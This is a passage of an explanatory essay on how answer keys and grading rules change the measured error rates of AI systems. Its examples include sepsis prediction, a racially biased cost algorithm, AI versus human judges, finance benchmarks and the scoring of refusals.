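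A simpler explanation for some of the drop is that less information is available earlier in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a basic model that ignores doctors' orders and uses vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 before patients met the criteria to 0.51 before treatment, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By that comparison, timing could account for about 0.09 of the 0.15 drop.

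The strictest count may also be a little too strict, because a doctor who orders a lactate test may only be checking, and a warning could still help. But when the researchers excluded only scores that came after an order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was still just 0.55. Alerts could also have changed some outcomes, though the researchers expect this effect to be small because an earlier study that excluded hospital stays eligible for alerts had similar results.

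The recorded time of an outcome also matters. Many sepsis models are trained on the Sepsis-3 definition. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A warning 2 hours before the patient met the definition would therefore count as early, even though it came 5 hours after the average clinician would have started treatment.

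Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, it did better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four US health systems, although most of its alerts were still false. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, got 0.86 for this version when they counted each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every score separately. Even counting only scores from before sepsis began gives the model credit for warnings issued after doctors had started treatment.

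### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

Often nobody records the outcome that matters, so developers use a stand-in that is easier to measure. Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm, which was meant to find patients with complex health needs by predicting how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Insurers record costs carefully, and sicker people usually cost more.

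The algorithm treated Black and white patients alike when judged by costs, but not when judged by health. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the score that qualified patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

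The cost figures were accurate, but a very ill patient who struggles to see a specialist can have low medical costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients had costs $1,801 a year lower than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and distrust of the health system all contribute to this gap. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but predicting costs accurately was enough to produce the bias.

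To estimate the effect on who gets help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a predictive system would not have in advance, so a retrained algorithm would probably raise the share by less.

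The researchers also trained three new models in the same way on different outcomes. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated as highest risk:

| Outcome used for training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

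The model trained on costs predicts costs best and the one trained on illness predicts illness best, much as Hekler and colleagues' networks each did best on the kind of label they were trained on. The differences in accuracy are modest, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily have thought the three outcomes were interchangeable.

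The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. Training the algorithm on a combination of predicted health and costs reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions is also a stand-in for health. It can miss undiagnosed illnesses, which may be more common among people who get less care. If the programme had made its patients much healthier, their later health would also have been a poor test of the original prediction. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

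### Good decisions and good results

Like the bank whose sound loans included a few defaults, a hospital can decide well and still get some bad results. Scoring by those results can even favour the worse of two policies. Consider 100 patients who each have a 20% chance of sepsis. Say that early treatment of a real case does ten units of good, while unnecessary antibiotics do one unit of harm. Treating all 100 then produces a net benefit of

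20 × 10 − 80 × 1 = 120 units

If treatment counts as correct only for patients who turn out to have sepsis, treating everyone has an error rate of 80% and treating nobody has an error rate of 20%, even though treating everyone is the policy that helps patients. With these values, treatment is worthwhile whenever the chance of sepsis is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, so most good decisions to treat near that threshold will look like mistakes afterwards.

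Weighting each mistake by the harm it does would put the two policies in the right order. An evaluator can also check the system's stated risks. If it gave 100 patients a 20% chance of sepsis, about 20 of them should develop it. This check requires many patients, because chance could easily produce any number from 12 to 28. For a single decision, a better test is whether it was reasonable at the time, which is the test malpractice juries apply.

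### Court rulings as an answer key

A judge's ruling is an outcome for the client because it decides who pays, but it is also one more professional's opinion about the law. The record of rulings is incomplete, like a bank's loan records, because most disputes settle or otherwise end without a published opinion.

Posner and Saran (2026) add in *Judge AI* that a published ruling may have been in a language model's training data. To avoid these problems, they gave GPT-4o a mock appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. Those researchers had varied whether an earlier decision supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. GPT-4o and the students mostly followed the earlier decision. The judges were influenced by sympathy and did not follow the earlier decision to any significant degree. When the earlier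 decision supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and the judges did so about 40% of the time.

This doesn't make the judges wrong, because the precedent was not binding. Remorse might also have been relevant to the defendant's state of mind.

Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) covers a more ordinary case with a clearer answer key. A woman suffers $750,000 of pain, disfigurement and other non-economic harm in a car accident, and the judge must choose between Kansas law, which caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which has no cap. A Wyoming court applies the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann, who designed the experiment, took that to be the state where both parties lived.

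GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. If the law as the designers defined it is the answer key, GPT-5's error rate is 0% and the judges' is 48%.

The judges' rulings could have served as the key instead. GPT-5 always gave the designers' answer, so it agreed with a judge only when the judge did too. Its error rate against the rulings is therefore 48%, with no change in its answers. If the key were the majority ruling in each of the experiment's eight versions, GPT-5 would be wrong in three of them, or 38%. The law called for the cap in all three. (Only about eight judges saw each version, so a few different votes could change this figure.)

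The judges tended to depart from the law by not applying the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, while the designers' key required it in 46%. Posner and Saran think many judges wanted the injured woman to receive full compensation, whether or not she was likeable. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps.

The designers' key is also disputable. Posner and Saran are not certain that South Dakota's flexible standard requires the law of the shared home state. The judges' error rate was about 55% in South Dakota and 23% in Wyoming, where the rule is clear, averaged across the four versions set in each state. Some of the South Dakota "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion.

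Posner doubts that strict rule-following makes a better judge. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argued that AI models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, which may differ from how judges reach their decisions. In the war crimes experiment, no judge mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Posner and Saran's 2025 version of *Judge AI* reports that they tried and failed to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge through prompting.

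Where the law leaves a wide choice, there may be no single correct legal answer to use as the key. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* used an expert consensus instead, comparing AI models' sentences in two fictional criminal cases with the average sentence chosen by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did.

Stating the law and predicting a judge's decision are different tasks, so each needs its own answer key. In one version of the car accident case, the court is in Wyoming, the accident happened in Kansas and the injured woman is sympathetic. Under the designers' key, the cap applies and she should receive $250,000, but about two thirds of the judges refused to apply the cap. If that share held for real judges, the expected award would be about $583,000, and an insurer that relied on the legally correct answer would offer far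 too little to settle.

Litigants, insurers and companies that fund lawsuits have reasons to want predictions of how judges will rule. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) notes earlier findings that rulings can depend on the time of day and on racial and gender bias. A system that used these patterns might predict rulings well, but a lawyer couldn't cite the patterns in court.

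## Financial answers checked against filings, expert judgment and later results

Most finance benchmarks test whether an AI system can find and use the numbers in a company's published reports. This is less ambitious than testing whether it can predict what the company or its share price will do, which is what investors want to know. Evaluators can look up many of the answers because large US companies file an annual report (the 10-K) and quarterly reports (the 10-Q) with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

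### FinanceBench and its successors

Pranab Islam and colleagues introduced FinanceBench in 2023. According to *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026), it has 10,231 questions about 40 US companies, and each question comes with an answer and supporting evidence from filings published between 2015 and 2023. Only 150 are public. *Bad Genius* (2026) describes three types of question. Some ask for a figure from a financial statement or a ratio of such figures. Others ask one of 25 standard analyst questions about a particular company, such as whether it pays a dividend. Annotators wrote the rest for a specific company and filing.

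Early results were poor. In one test that Fortune (2023) reported, Meta's Llama 2 could search a database of filings but answered only 19% of the questions correctly. It got 70% wrong and did not answer the other 11%.

*Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) reports that chartered financial analysts wrote the answers, so the answer key depends partly on expert judgment. The paper sorts 141 of the 150 public questions by difficulty. Fifty-three ask for a single figure, but nine ask the system to calculate a measure and decide whether it is healthy, a judgment that no filing can settle. The paper calls the remaining nine public questions, which it did not sort, unusable because their source documents are broken or missing. If an evaluator left those in and counted them as mistakes, a system that read every available filing perfectly would still have an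 error rate of 6%.

Later benchmarks rely on experts to different degrees. Finance professionals wrote 537 questions for *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), along with answers and step-by-step solutions, and a different expert then checked each calculation. Most of the questions require several documents. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) introduces FinRAG-QA, which has 999 financial indicators for banks from 209 documents.

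Filing-Evidence, the benchmark in *Show Your Work* (2026), takes the correct answers to its 1,000 questions from machine-readable tags in 90 recent filings by 45 large companies. The tags, which companies embed in a format called inline XBRL, identify what each number means and which period it covers. A system sees three pages and has to support its answer with an exact quotation. An exact quotation can still accompany a wrong answer, for instance if it comes from the previous year's column, so the benchmark also counts wrong values that pass every check.

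### When a filing supports more than one answer

*AgenticRAG* (2026) describes FinanceBench's questions about figures and ratios as easy to verify because each has "a single unambiguous answer". Such a question has a single answer only if it specifies the period, the version of the accounts and the formula.

Suppose a company's 2024 report gives revenue of $5,000 million. The company sells a division in 2025, and its next report restates 2024 revenue as $4,600 million to cover only the businesses it kept. Both figures are correct and come from a primary source, but they differ by 8%.

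Fiscal years cause a similar problem. Two retailers whose fiscal years both end on 31 January 2026 may label them differently, one as fiscal 2025 and the other as fiscal 2026. An evaluator who asks for "2025 revenue" may mean one year while the system reports another.

Rounding matters most when the answer is a small difference between large numbers. Revenue that rises from $4,140 million to $4,270 million has grown by 3.1%, but someone who uses the rounded figures in the report's introduction, $4.1 billion and $4.3 billion, gets 4.9%. Those two answers would not match even with a tolerance of 1%.

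Ratios can also have several accepted definitions. Return on assets is profit divided by assets, but a company's assets change during the year. With a profit of $60 million and assets that grow from $800 million to $1,200 million, the return is 5% on year-end assets and 6% on average assets. If 10 of 150 questions use this ratio and the answer key always uses the year-end figure, a system that always uses the average will have an error rate almost 7 points higher than one that follows the key's convention, even if both read the accounts equally well.

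The evaluator can remove most of these ambiguities by stating the formula and naming the report, but good questions are still hard to write. In the first three rounds of quality checks for Filing-Evidence, 87, 76 and 96 of 100 questions passed. The numbers came from the same source throughout, and the failures were due to the wording. Real users rarely word their questions so carefully. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* describes another benchmark, FinDER, whose 5,703 questions keep the jargon, abbreviations and ambiguity of real searches. A precise benchmark may therefore fairly measure how well a system reads filings but understate how often it would misunderstand an analyst.

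### What experts changed in companies' own labels

The tags that companies attach to numbers in their filings can also be wrong. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MultiFinGround, a benchmark built from the 2025 annual reports of 90 companies, 30 each in English, French and Greek. The companies' finance staff had tagged the numbers using the taxonomy of the international accounting standards (IFRS).

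In one task, the system sees marked numbers from all three languages and chooses which of four accounting concepts they share. In another, it gets the concept and has to find every matching number in the same excerpts. If a French report gives revenue of €280 million for this year and €250 million for last year, the system must select both. Six of the models scored as follows in October 2026:

| Model | Concept recognised | Numbers found, with partial credit (F1) | Exactly the right numbers |
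|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.3% | 88.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.5% | 86.2% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.4% | 89.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.3% | 86.2% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.8% | 87.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 99.0% | 90.4% | 71.8% |

Most of these are smaller or cheaper models, and the first four ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest current systems would probably do better.

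Two accounting experts, who both co-wrote the paper, independently reviewed 10% of the items and then discussed their disagreements. They corrected 1.3% of the labels in the task of identifying financial figures and 2.1% in the task of finding every number. They also judged 5.1% of the wrong options in the multiple-choice task to be ambiguous because a careful reader might choose them. They dropped a few items for reasons such as missing table headers.

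Qian and colleagues then scored the same model outputs on the audited items against both the original and the corrected labels. None of the eight main models' scores changed by more than 1.4 points, while replacing the labels in MedCalc-Bench changed scores by 16 to 23 points. The companies' tags seem to be a much better answer key than the one GPT-4 extracted from patient notes.

But the 1.4 points refer to the score with partial credit. Mistakes in tags tend to cluster, because one wrong tag can affect a whole row of figures. The corrected 2.1% of labels were in 8 of the 52 audited groups of excerpts, or 15%. A system that had to select exactly the right numbers would fail all eight against the original labels, even if its accounting was perfect. If 15% of the groups in the 90% of the benchmark that the experts did not review also contain a wrong label, a perfect accountant would have an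 error rate of about 14%, half that of the best model in the table. The sample is small, so the true share of affected groups could plausibly be from 8% to 28%.

The model is prompted to identify which numbers "are tagged with the target concept", so the company's tag is correct by definition, much as the banks' average was for LIBOR. The experts judged which concept the number expressed under IFRS, regardless of the company's tag. An investor comparing companies needs an answer key based on the experts' judgments, while a programmer reproducing a database of tags needs one based on the company's tags.

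Tags can also be missing. European rules require individual tags mainly for numbers in the primary financial statements, while a single tag can cover a whole note to the accounts. Qian and colleagues therefore left 2,244 untagged amounts unscored. If they had treated every untagged number as non-financial, a system would have lost points for correctly recognising a sum of money.

### Rubrics by finance professionals

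Many questions that people ask a financial adviser have no answer in a filing. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, has 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, which professionals wrote based on their own work. The finance experts needed a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. As in HealthBench, each task has a rubric, and an AI model marks the answers.

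Independent experts agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were valid. This is reassuring, but approving a criterion is easier than writing one, and a second expert might have written a different rubric.

Akyürek and colleagues also had pairs of experts mark the same answers on 101 tasks. The experts' kappa was 0.589, higher than the HealthBench physicians' figure of just under 0.4. If about half of the criteria were met, the two experts disagreed on roughly a fifth of them. GPT-4.1 had an average kappa of 0.605 with the experts, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with them somewhat less, at 0.535.

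The best finance score in 2025 was 0.51, or 0.39 on a "hard" subset. Financial accuracy is only one of the seven categories of criteria behind these scores. An accurate answer can lose points because it is impractical or does not show its working, so the scores do not imply that half or more of the advice was false. The hard subset consists of the 300 finance tasks on which the tested models had the lowest average scores, so the low result there is partly due to how the tasks were selected.

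Experts can also label short texts instead of writing rubrics. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on two finance datasets with consensus labels. For one dataset, experts had sorted statements from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee according to whether they pointed towards higher or lower interest rates. GPT-4o matched the experts on 68.5% of 200 examples. These labels are a poor test of whether a model can predict rates, because the committee can cut rates a month after a statement that clearly pointed towards higher ones.

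### The report that chatbots fail 57% of financial questions

In September 2026, several headlines reported that AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time. The claim comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026) by Saturn, a British company that sells AI tools to financial advice firms and so has a commercial interest in showing that general chatbots are unreliable. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions on topics such as pensions, tax, debt and mortgages, and repeated each question five times. The 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time on average.

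Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, explains that an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The key therefore combines primary sources, such as tax rules, with Saturn's judgment about which points an answer must include. Randall gives the shares for four types of failure. The table converts them into shares of all answers, on the assumption that they also apply to the 17 current models:

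| Reason for failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Missing a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Outdated guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| All other failures | 36.1% | 20.6% |

More than half of the failures were therefore incomplete answers. If every failure in the last row contained a false statement, about 25% of all answers were wrong rather than incomplete. If none of them did, the figure was about 5%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, because Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* mentions both calculation errors and missing risk warnings. (An answer classed as incomplete might also have contained a smaller mistake.)

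A strict standard can produce a high failure rate even when most of the content is right. A model that met each of a question's eight requirements 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 43% of the time, which is also the average pass rate in Saturn's test. The standard may also explain why models failed 46% of the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation. They failed 88% of the hard questions, which involved several interacting tax rules.

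Some omissions are serious. A saver who learns about a tax allowance but not its deadline may still lose the money. Some of the false answers could also have cost people money. According to Actuarial Post, one mistake about pension tax could have led to a £17,500 charge. Another model invented a rule that graduates could stop repaying their student loans if they moved abroad. The results support checking a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but they don't show that 57% of answers would lead people to a bad decision.

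The failure rate also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning failed 39% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 82%, so the 57% average doesn't represent either model. Because the roughly 10,000 answers all came from the same 121 questions, a different set of questions could have given quite a different average.

Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* describes research with a more favourable result. AI advice encouraged people to save more, diversify their investments and take less risk as they aged, though it often adjusted poorly to shocks such as unemployment. These findings do not contradict Saturn's, because the two studies tested different answers against different standards, and an answer can recommend sensible saving and still omit a tax limit.

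### Reported and adjusted earnings

Evaluators can check a forecast against what happened, but companies often publish more than one version of what happened. Suppose an AI system forecasts that a company will earn $2.10 per share. The company closes a factory that year at a cost of $0.32 per share. Its reported earnings, which follow accounting standards and include this cost, are $1.80. Its adjusted earnings, which leave out costs that management considers unusual, are $2.12. A second system had forecast $1.85:

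| Forecast | Error against reported earnings ($1.80) | Error against adjusted earnings ($2.12) |
|---|---|---|
| $2.10 | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| $1.85 | 2.8% | 12.7% |

The ranking of the two forecasts reverses, although neither has changed. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company would earn more than $2.00, also reverses.

Adjusted earnings are often the better guide to what a business will earn in a normal year. But management chooses what to leave out, and a company that excludes "unusual" costs every year can make itself look more profitable than it is. Reported earnings give management less discretion, though a one-off gain or loss can dominate them. An evaluator should choose the measure before asking for a forecast, so that a vendor can't later pick whichever one makes its system look better.

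### Luck in investment returns

Luck affects investment returns so much that a few years of them are a poor measure of skill, even though returns seem like a natural ground truth for investment advice because clients care about how much money they make. Suppose an AI system picks portfolios that beat the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If its yearly results are normally distributed, this very valuable system would still do worse than the market in about 42% of years.

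The uncertainty in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of years. After 25 years it is still 10 / √25 = 2 points, as large as the system's advantage. Statistical significance usually requires an advantage about twice as large as its uncertainty, so the uncertainty would have to fall to 1 point, which would take 100 years.

Testing many systems makes lucky results more likely. If 100 systems have no skill and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year, about three will beat it five years in a row. An advertisement showing only those three would look impressive. Scoring daily forecasts for hundreds of companies provides more data, but less than it seems to, because share prices tend to rise and fall together.

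Grading advice by its returns can also make reckless advice look correct, just as repayment can make a reckless loan look correct. For example, telling a retired teacher to put all her savings into one company would look correct if the company's shares rose.

### When the system already knows what happened

Waiting for results takes time, so evaluators often test forecasts on past events. A language model's training data may include the outcomes of those events, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose an evaluator asks whether each of 100 companies beat its profit forecast in 2023. A model has memorized the answer for 40 of them and is right 55% of the time on the other 60. It scores 40 + 33 = 73%, so its measured error rate is 27%, but it would be 45% on companies whose results the model had not memorized. An older model that has memorized none of the results and is right 60% of the time is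 better at forecasting, but it would score 13 points lower.

Every entry in this key is correct, so rechecking them would not reveal the problem. Telling the model to pretend it is early 2023 doesn't remove what it has learned. Hiding the company's name helps only if the remaining details don't identify it, and it also removes information a real forecaster would have.

Using events that took place after the model's training data ends, and blocking any search tool from finding later articles, is safer. The safest method is to record forecasts before the event. A benchmark made from recent documents is protected only until newer models are trained on them. *Finance Agent Benchmark* focuses on documents from 2024 onwards. Most models' training data ended before then when experts wrote the questions, but newer models may have been trained on those documents. This matters less for looking up a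 figure than for forecasting, because a memorized revenue figure is still correct. But the score may then overstate how well the system would read a filing that wasn't in its training data.

The data that the evaluator supplies can also contain later information. If a test of forecasts for 2019 uses accounts that a company restated in 2021, the system has information that no investor had at the time. A database that lists only surviving companies has a similar effect, because it leaves out those that went bankrupt.

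### Which comparisons use the same answers

Qian and colleagues' audit compares the same AI outputs against two sets of labels. Both sets come from company reports, so the audit measures the effect of correcting an answer key, not of replacing filings with another source. In PRBench, experts and AI judges marked the same answers, but they all used the same rubrics. The earnings example compares the same forecasts against two outcomes, but its numbers are invented.

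The other results come from different questions and usually different models. For example, Saturn's 57% error rate and the best model's 28% in MultiFinGround do not show that expert judgment is twice as strict as a filing. No published study appears to have scored the same set of real AI answers in finance against even two of the three sources, so finance has no clear equivalent to the studies of skin cancer and choice of law.

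An evaluator could run such a study by asking AI systems whether each of several hundred companies will cut its dividend within a year, and why. The cash and debt figures in the answers could be checked against the latest filings. Credit analysts could rate the reasoning before anyone knew the result, and a year later the predictions could be compared with what the companies did. An answer could quote every figure correctly and persuade the analysts but still be wrong, for example because the company's largest customer later went bankrupt. Dividends suit this design better than loans because a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

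## How grading rules change the error rate when the key stays the same

Even with a fixed answer key, the error rate depends on what the evaluator counts. Suppose each answer contains 20 statements, and each statement independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that an answer has no mistakes is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of answers contain at least one. The evaluator could truthfully report an error rate of 1% per statement or 18% per answer. With 50 statements per answer, the per-answer rate would be about 40%. If mistakes cluster, fewer answers contain one. At the same 1% rate per statement, if mistakes always came five to an answer, only 4% of the 20-statement answers would contain any.

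OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates on typical ChatGPT requests both per claim and per response. The share of factual claims containing an error was 26% lower for gpt-5-main, the faster version of GPT-5, than for the older GPT-4o, and the share of responses with at least one major error was 44% lower. For gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version, the reductions compared with the older o3 were 65% and 78%. The two measures differ in severity as well as unit, because only the claim figures include minor errors.

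### Ten answers under eight rules

Suppose an AI system answers ten questions about medicines. The key for each question has four points: the dose, how often to take it, how to take it and the main warning. Answers 1 to 4 match the key on every point. The others each have one problem:

- Answer 5 gives a dose of 670 mg where the key has 667 mg.
- Answer 6 gives 260 mg where the key has 250 mg.
- Answer 7 leaves out that the patient should take the medicine with food.
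- Answer 8 leaves out a dangerous interaction with a blood thinner.
- Answer 9 gives ten times the correct dose.
- Answer 10 is a refusal.

| Grading rule | What counts as a mistake | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All four points required, exact dose, refusal wrong | Answers 5 to 10 | 60% |
| Same, but dose within 1% | Answers 6 to 10 | 50% |
| Same, but dose within 5% | Answers 7 to 10 | 40% |
| Dose within 5%, refusal neutral | Answers 7 to 9, out of ten | 30% |
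| Dose within 5%, refusal left out | Answers 7 to 9, out of nine | 33% |
| Dose within 5%, harmful mistakes only | Answers 8 and 9 | 20% |
| Dose within 5%, partial credit, refusal scores zero | 7 of 40 points missed | 17.5% |
| Dose within 5%, false statements only | 1 of 34 statements | 3% |

The lowest rate comes from a rule that doesn't count omissions, so it excludes answer 8, which could kill the patient. The highest comes from a rule that counts a 3 mg rounding difference the same as a tenfold overdose.

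### Tolerance for numbers and wording

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, applied different rules to the same real answers. Twelve models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Under the strict rule, a program compared the text and numbers in each answer with the key. Under another rule, a small AI model, phi4-mini, judged whether the answer had the same substance as the key. The most lenient rule accepted an answer if either the program or the judge did. (Pall used only the program for the 62 questions with a yes-or-no answer.) These are the error rates for five of the models:

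| Model | Strict matching | AI judge | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.3% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 16.3% | 11.3% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.2% | 12.8% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.9% | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 24.9% | 7.6% | 2.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks tenth of the twelve models under strict matching and first under the AI judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from first to ninth, although its error rate stays the same, because the other models' error rates drop. DeepSeek-R1-Distill moves from last place to joint first when an answer counts as correct if either strict matching or the judge accepts it, because the judge can then add correct answers but not remove any.

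Strict matching could fail an answer for writing "50%" where the key had "fifty per cent". The difference matters if another program has to read the output, but a compliance officer would hardly notice it. The AI judge is closer to what a human reader needs, though it also makes mistakes. On 174 answers where phi4-mini and a second judge disagreed, Pall agreed with phi4-mini only 43% of the time. The second judge once accepted 190 billion rupees where the key had 330 billion, apparently because the working looked sound.

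Pall's instructions let the judge accept numbers within 1% of the key, and Pall then ran the judge again without that allowance. A consistent judge would accept at least as many answers with the allowance as without it, but 11 of the 12 models scored lower with it. LLaMA-3.3-70B's error rate rose from 5.7% without the allowance to 11.3% with it. Adding the allowance seems to have changed verdicts that had nothing to do with rounding. When the answer is a number, an ordinary program can apply a tolerance more reliably than a small language model.

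### Partial credit or every criterion

Graders can score an answer by the share of rubric criteria it meets, or pass it only if it meets all of them. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, with about four criteria each. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, met 39.5% of the criteria on average and all of them in 24.0% of attempts. Its error rate is therefore 60.5% under the first rule and 76.0% under the second. If it had met each criterion independently at the 39.5% rate, it would have completed only about 2% of four-criterion tasks, so it evidently does some tasks completely and others very badly.

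The gap is much wider in a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*, describe tasks modelled on how large law firms assign and review work. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* gives the example of a fictional $458 million takeover. The system has to find the contract clauses that a change of ownership would trigger and draft a memo for the board. That task has 57 criteria, and missing one means failing the task. Vals AI lists results for current models, given here as error rates:

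| Model | Criteria failed | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3.7% | 72.9% |
| Wonder Full | 3.9% | 76.7% |
| Muse Ember | 4.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5.4% | 83.7% |

Muse Ember fails more criteria than Wonder Full but meets every criterion on more tasks, so its mistakes must be concentrated in fewer tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), which covers a separate run on 120 private tasks, also uses the share of tasks with every criterion met as its main measure.

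An all-or-nothing rule makes sense if a board will rely on the memo, because one overlooked clause could change the price. But under this rule, a single mistake by the grader can also fail a good memo. When Vidgen and colleagues checked their AI grader against experts, it rejected 4 of the 212 criteria that the experts had marked as met, or 1.9%. If a grader made independent mistakes at that rate, a perfect memo with 57 criteria would pass only about a third of the time. Some of the work that failed in Harvey's benchmark may therefore have been good but wrongly marked.

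Evaluators can also weight criteria by importance. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment banking, a criterion is worth 1 point if it is nice to have, 3 if minor, 5 if major and 10 if critical. A task has 150 criteria on average, so even a critical one can be a small part of the total score. If a rubric has 10 critical criteria, 20 major, 20 minor and 40 that are nice to have, the maximum is 300 points. An answer that misses one critical criterion and meets all the others still scores 97%. Evaluators could instead make the critical criteria compulsory and average the rest.

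Rubrics can also penalise true statements. Akyürek and colleagues subtract points for unwanted content, such as a discussion of an irrelevant section of the US tax code. A longer answer may then score lower even if everything in it is correct.

Graders also need a rule for criteria that don't apply to an answer. For example, a legal answer may be complete without discussing damages if the claim is clearly too late. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) recommends recording "not met", "not applicable" and "uncertain" separately, so that an answer doesn't lose marks for omitting an unnecessary step. The paper also notes that graders agree more often on yes-or-no verdicts than on partial credit. A finer scale may therefore describe an answer better but make the score less repeatable.

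### Refusals

Results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much the treatment of refusals can matter. OpenAI reports the share of questions each model answered correctly and the share it answered wrongly. The remainder should be questions that the model declined to answer, which gives three possible error rates:

| Model | Declined | Refusals wrong | Refusals neutral | Refusals left out |
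|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 5% | 45% | 40% | 42% |
| o3 | 0% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 78% | 26% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 76% | 75% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 58% | 89% | 31% | 74% |

The smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, ranks last of the five if refusals count as mistakes but second if they are neutral. Counting refusals as mistakes makes gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini look about equally good, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A low rate of false answers can hide how rarely a system is useful, as with the incomplete answers from legal research tools.

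An evaluator can put a price on wrong answers instead. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. A system that has a probability *p* of being right gains by answering only if

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

If *k* is 0, guessing never lowers the score. If *k* is 3, the system should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. In the SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini until *k* reaches about 2.4, after which the smaller, more cautious model scores higher. The right value of *k* depends on the use, because a wrong drug dose does far more harm than a wrong date in a first draft that someone will check.

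### Several error rates from HealthBench

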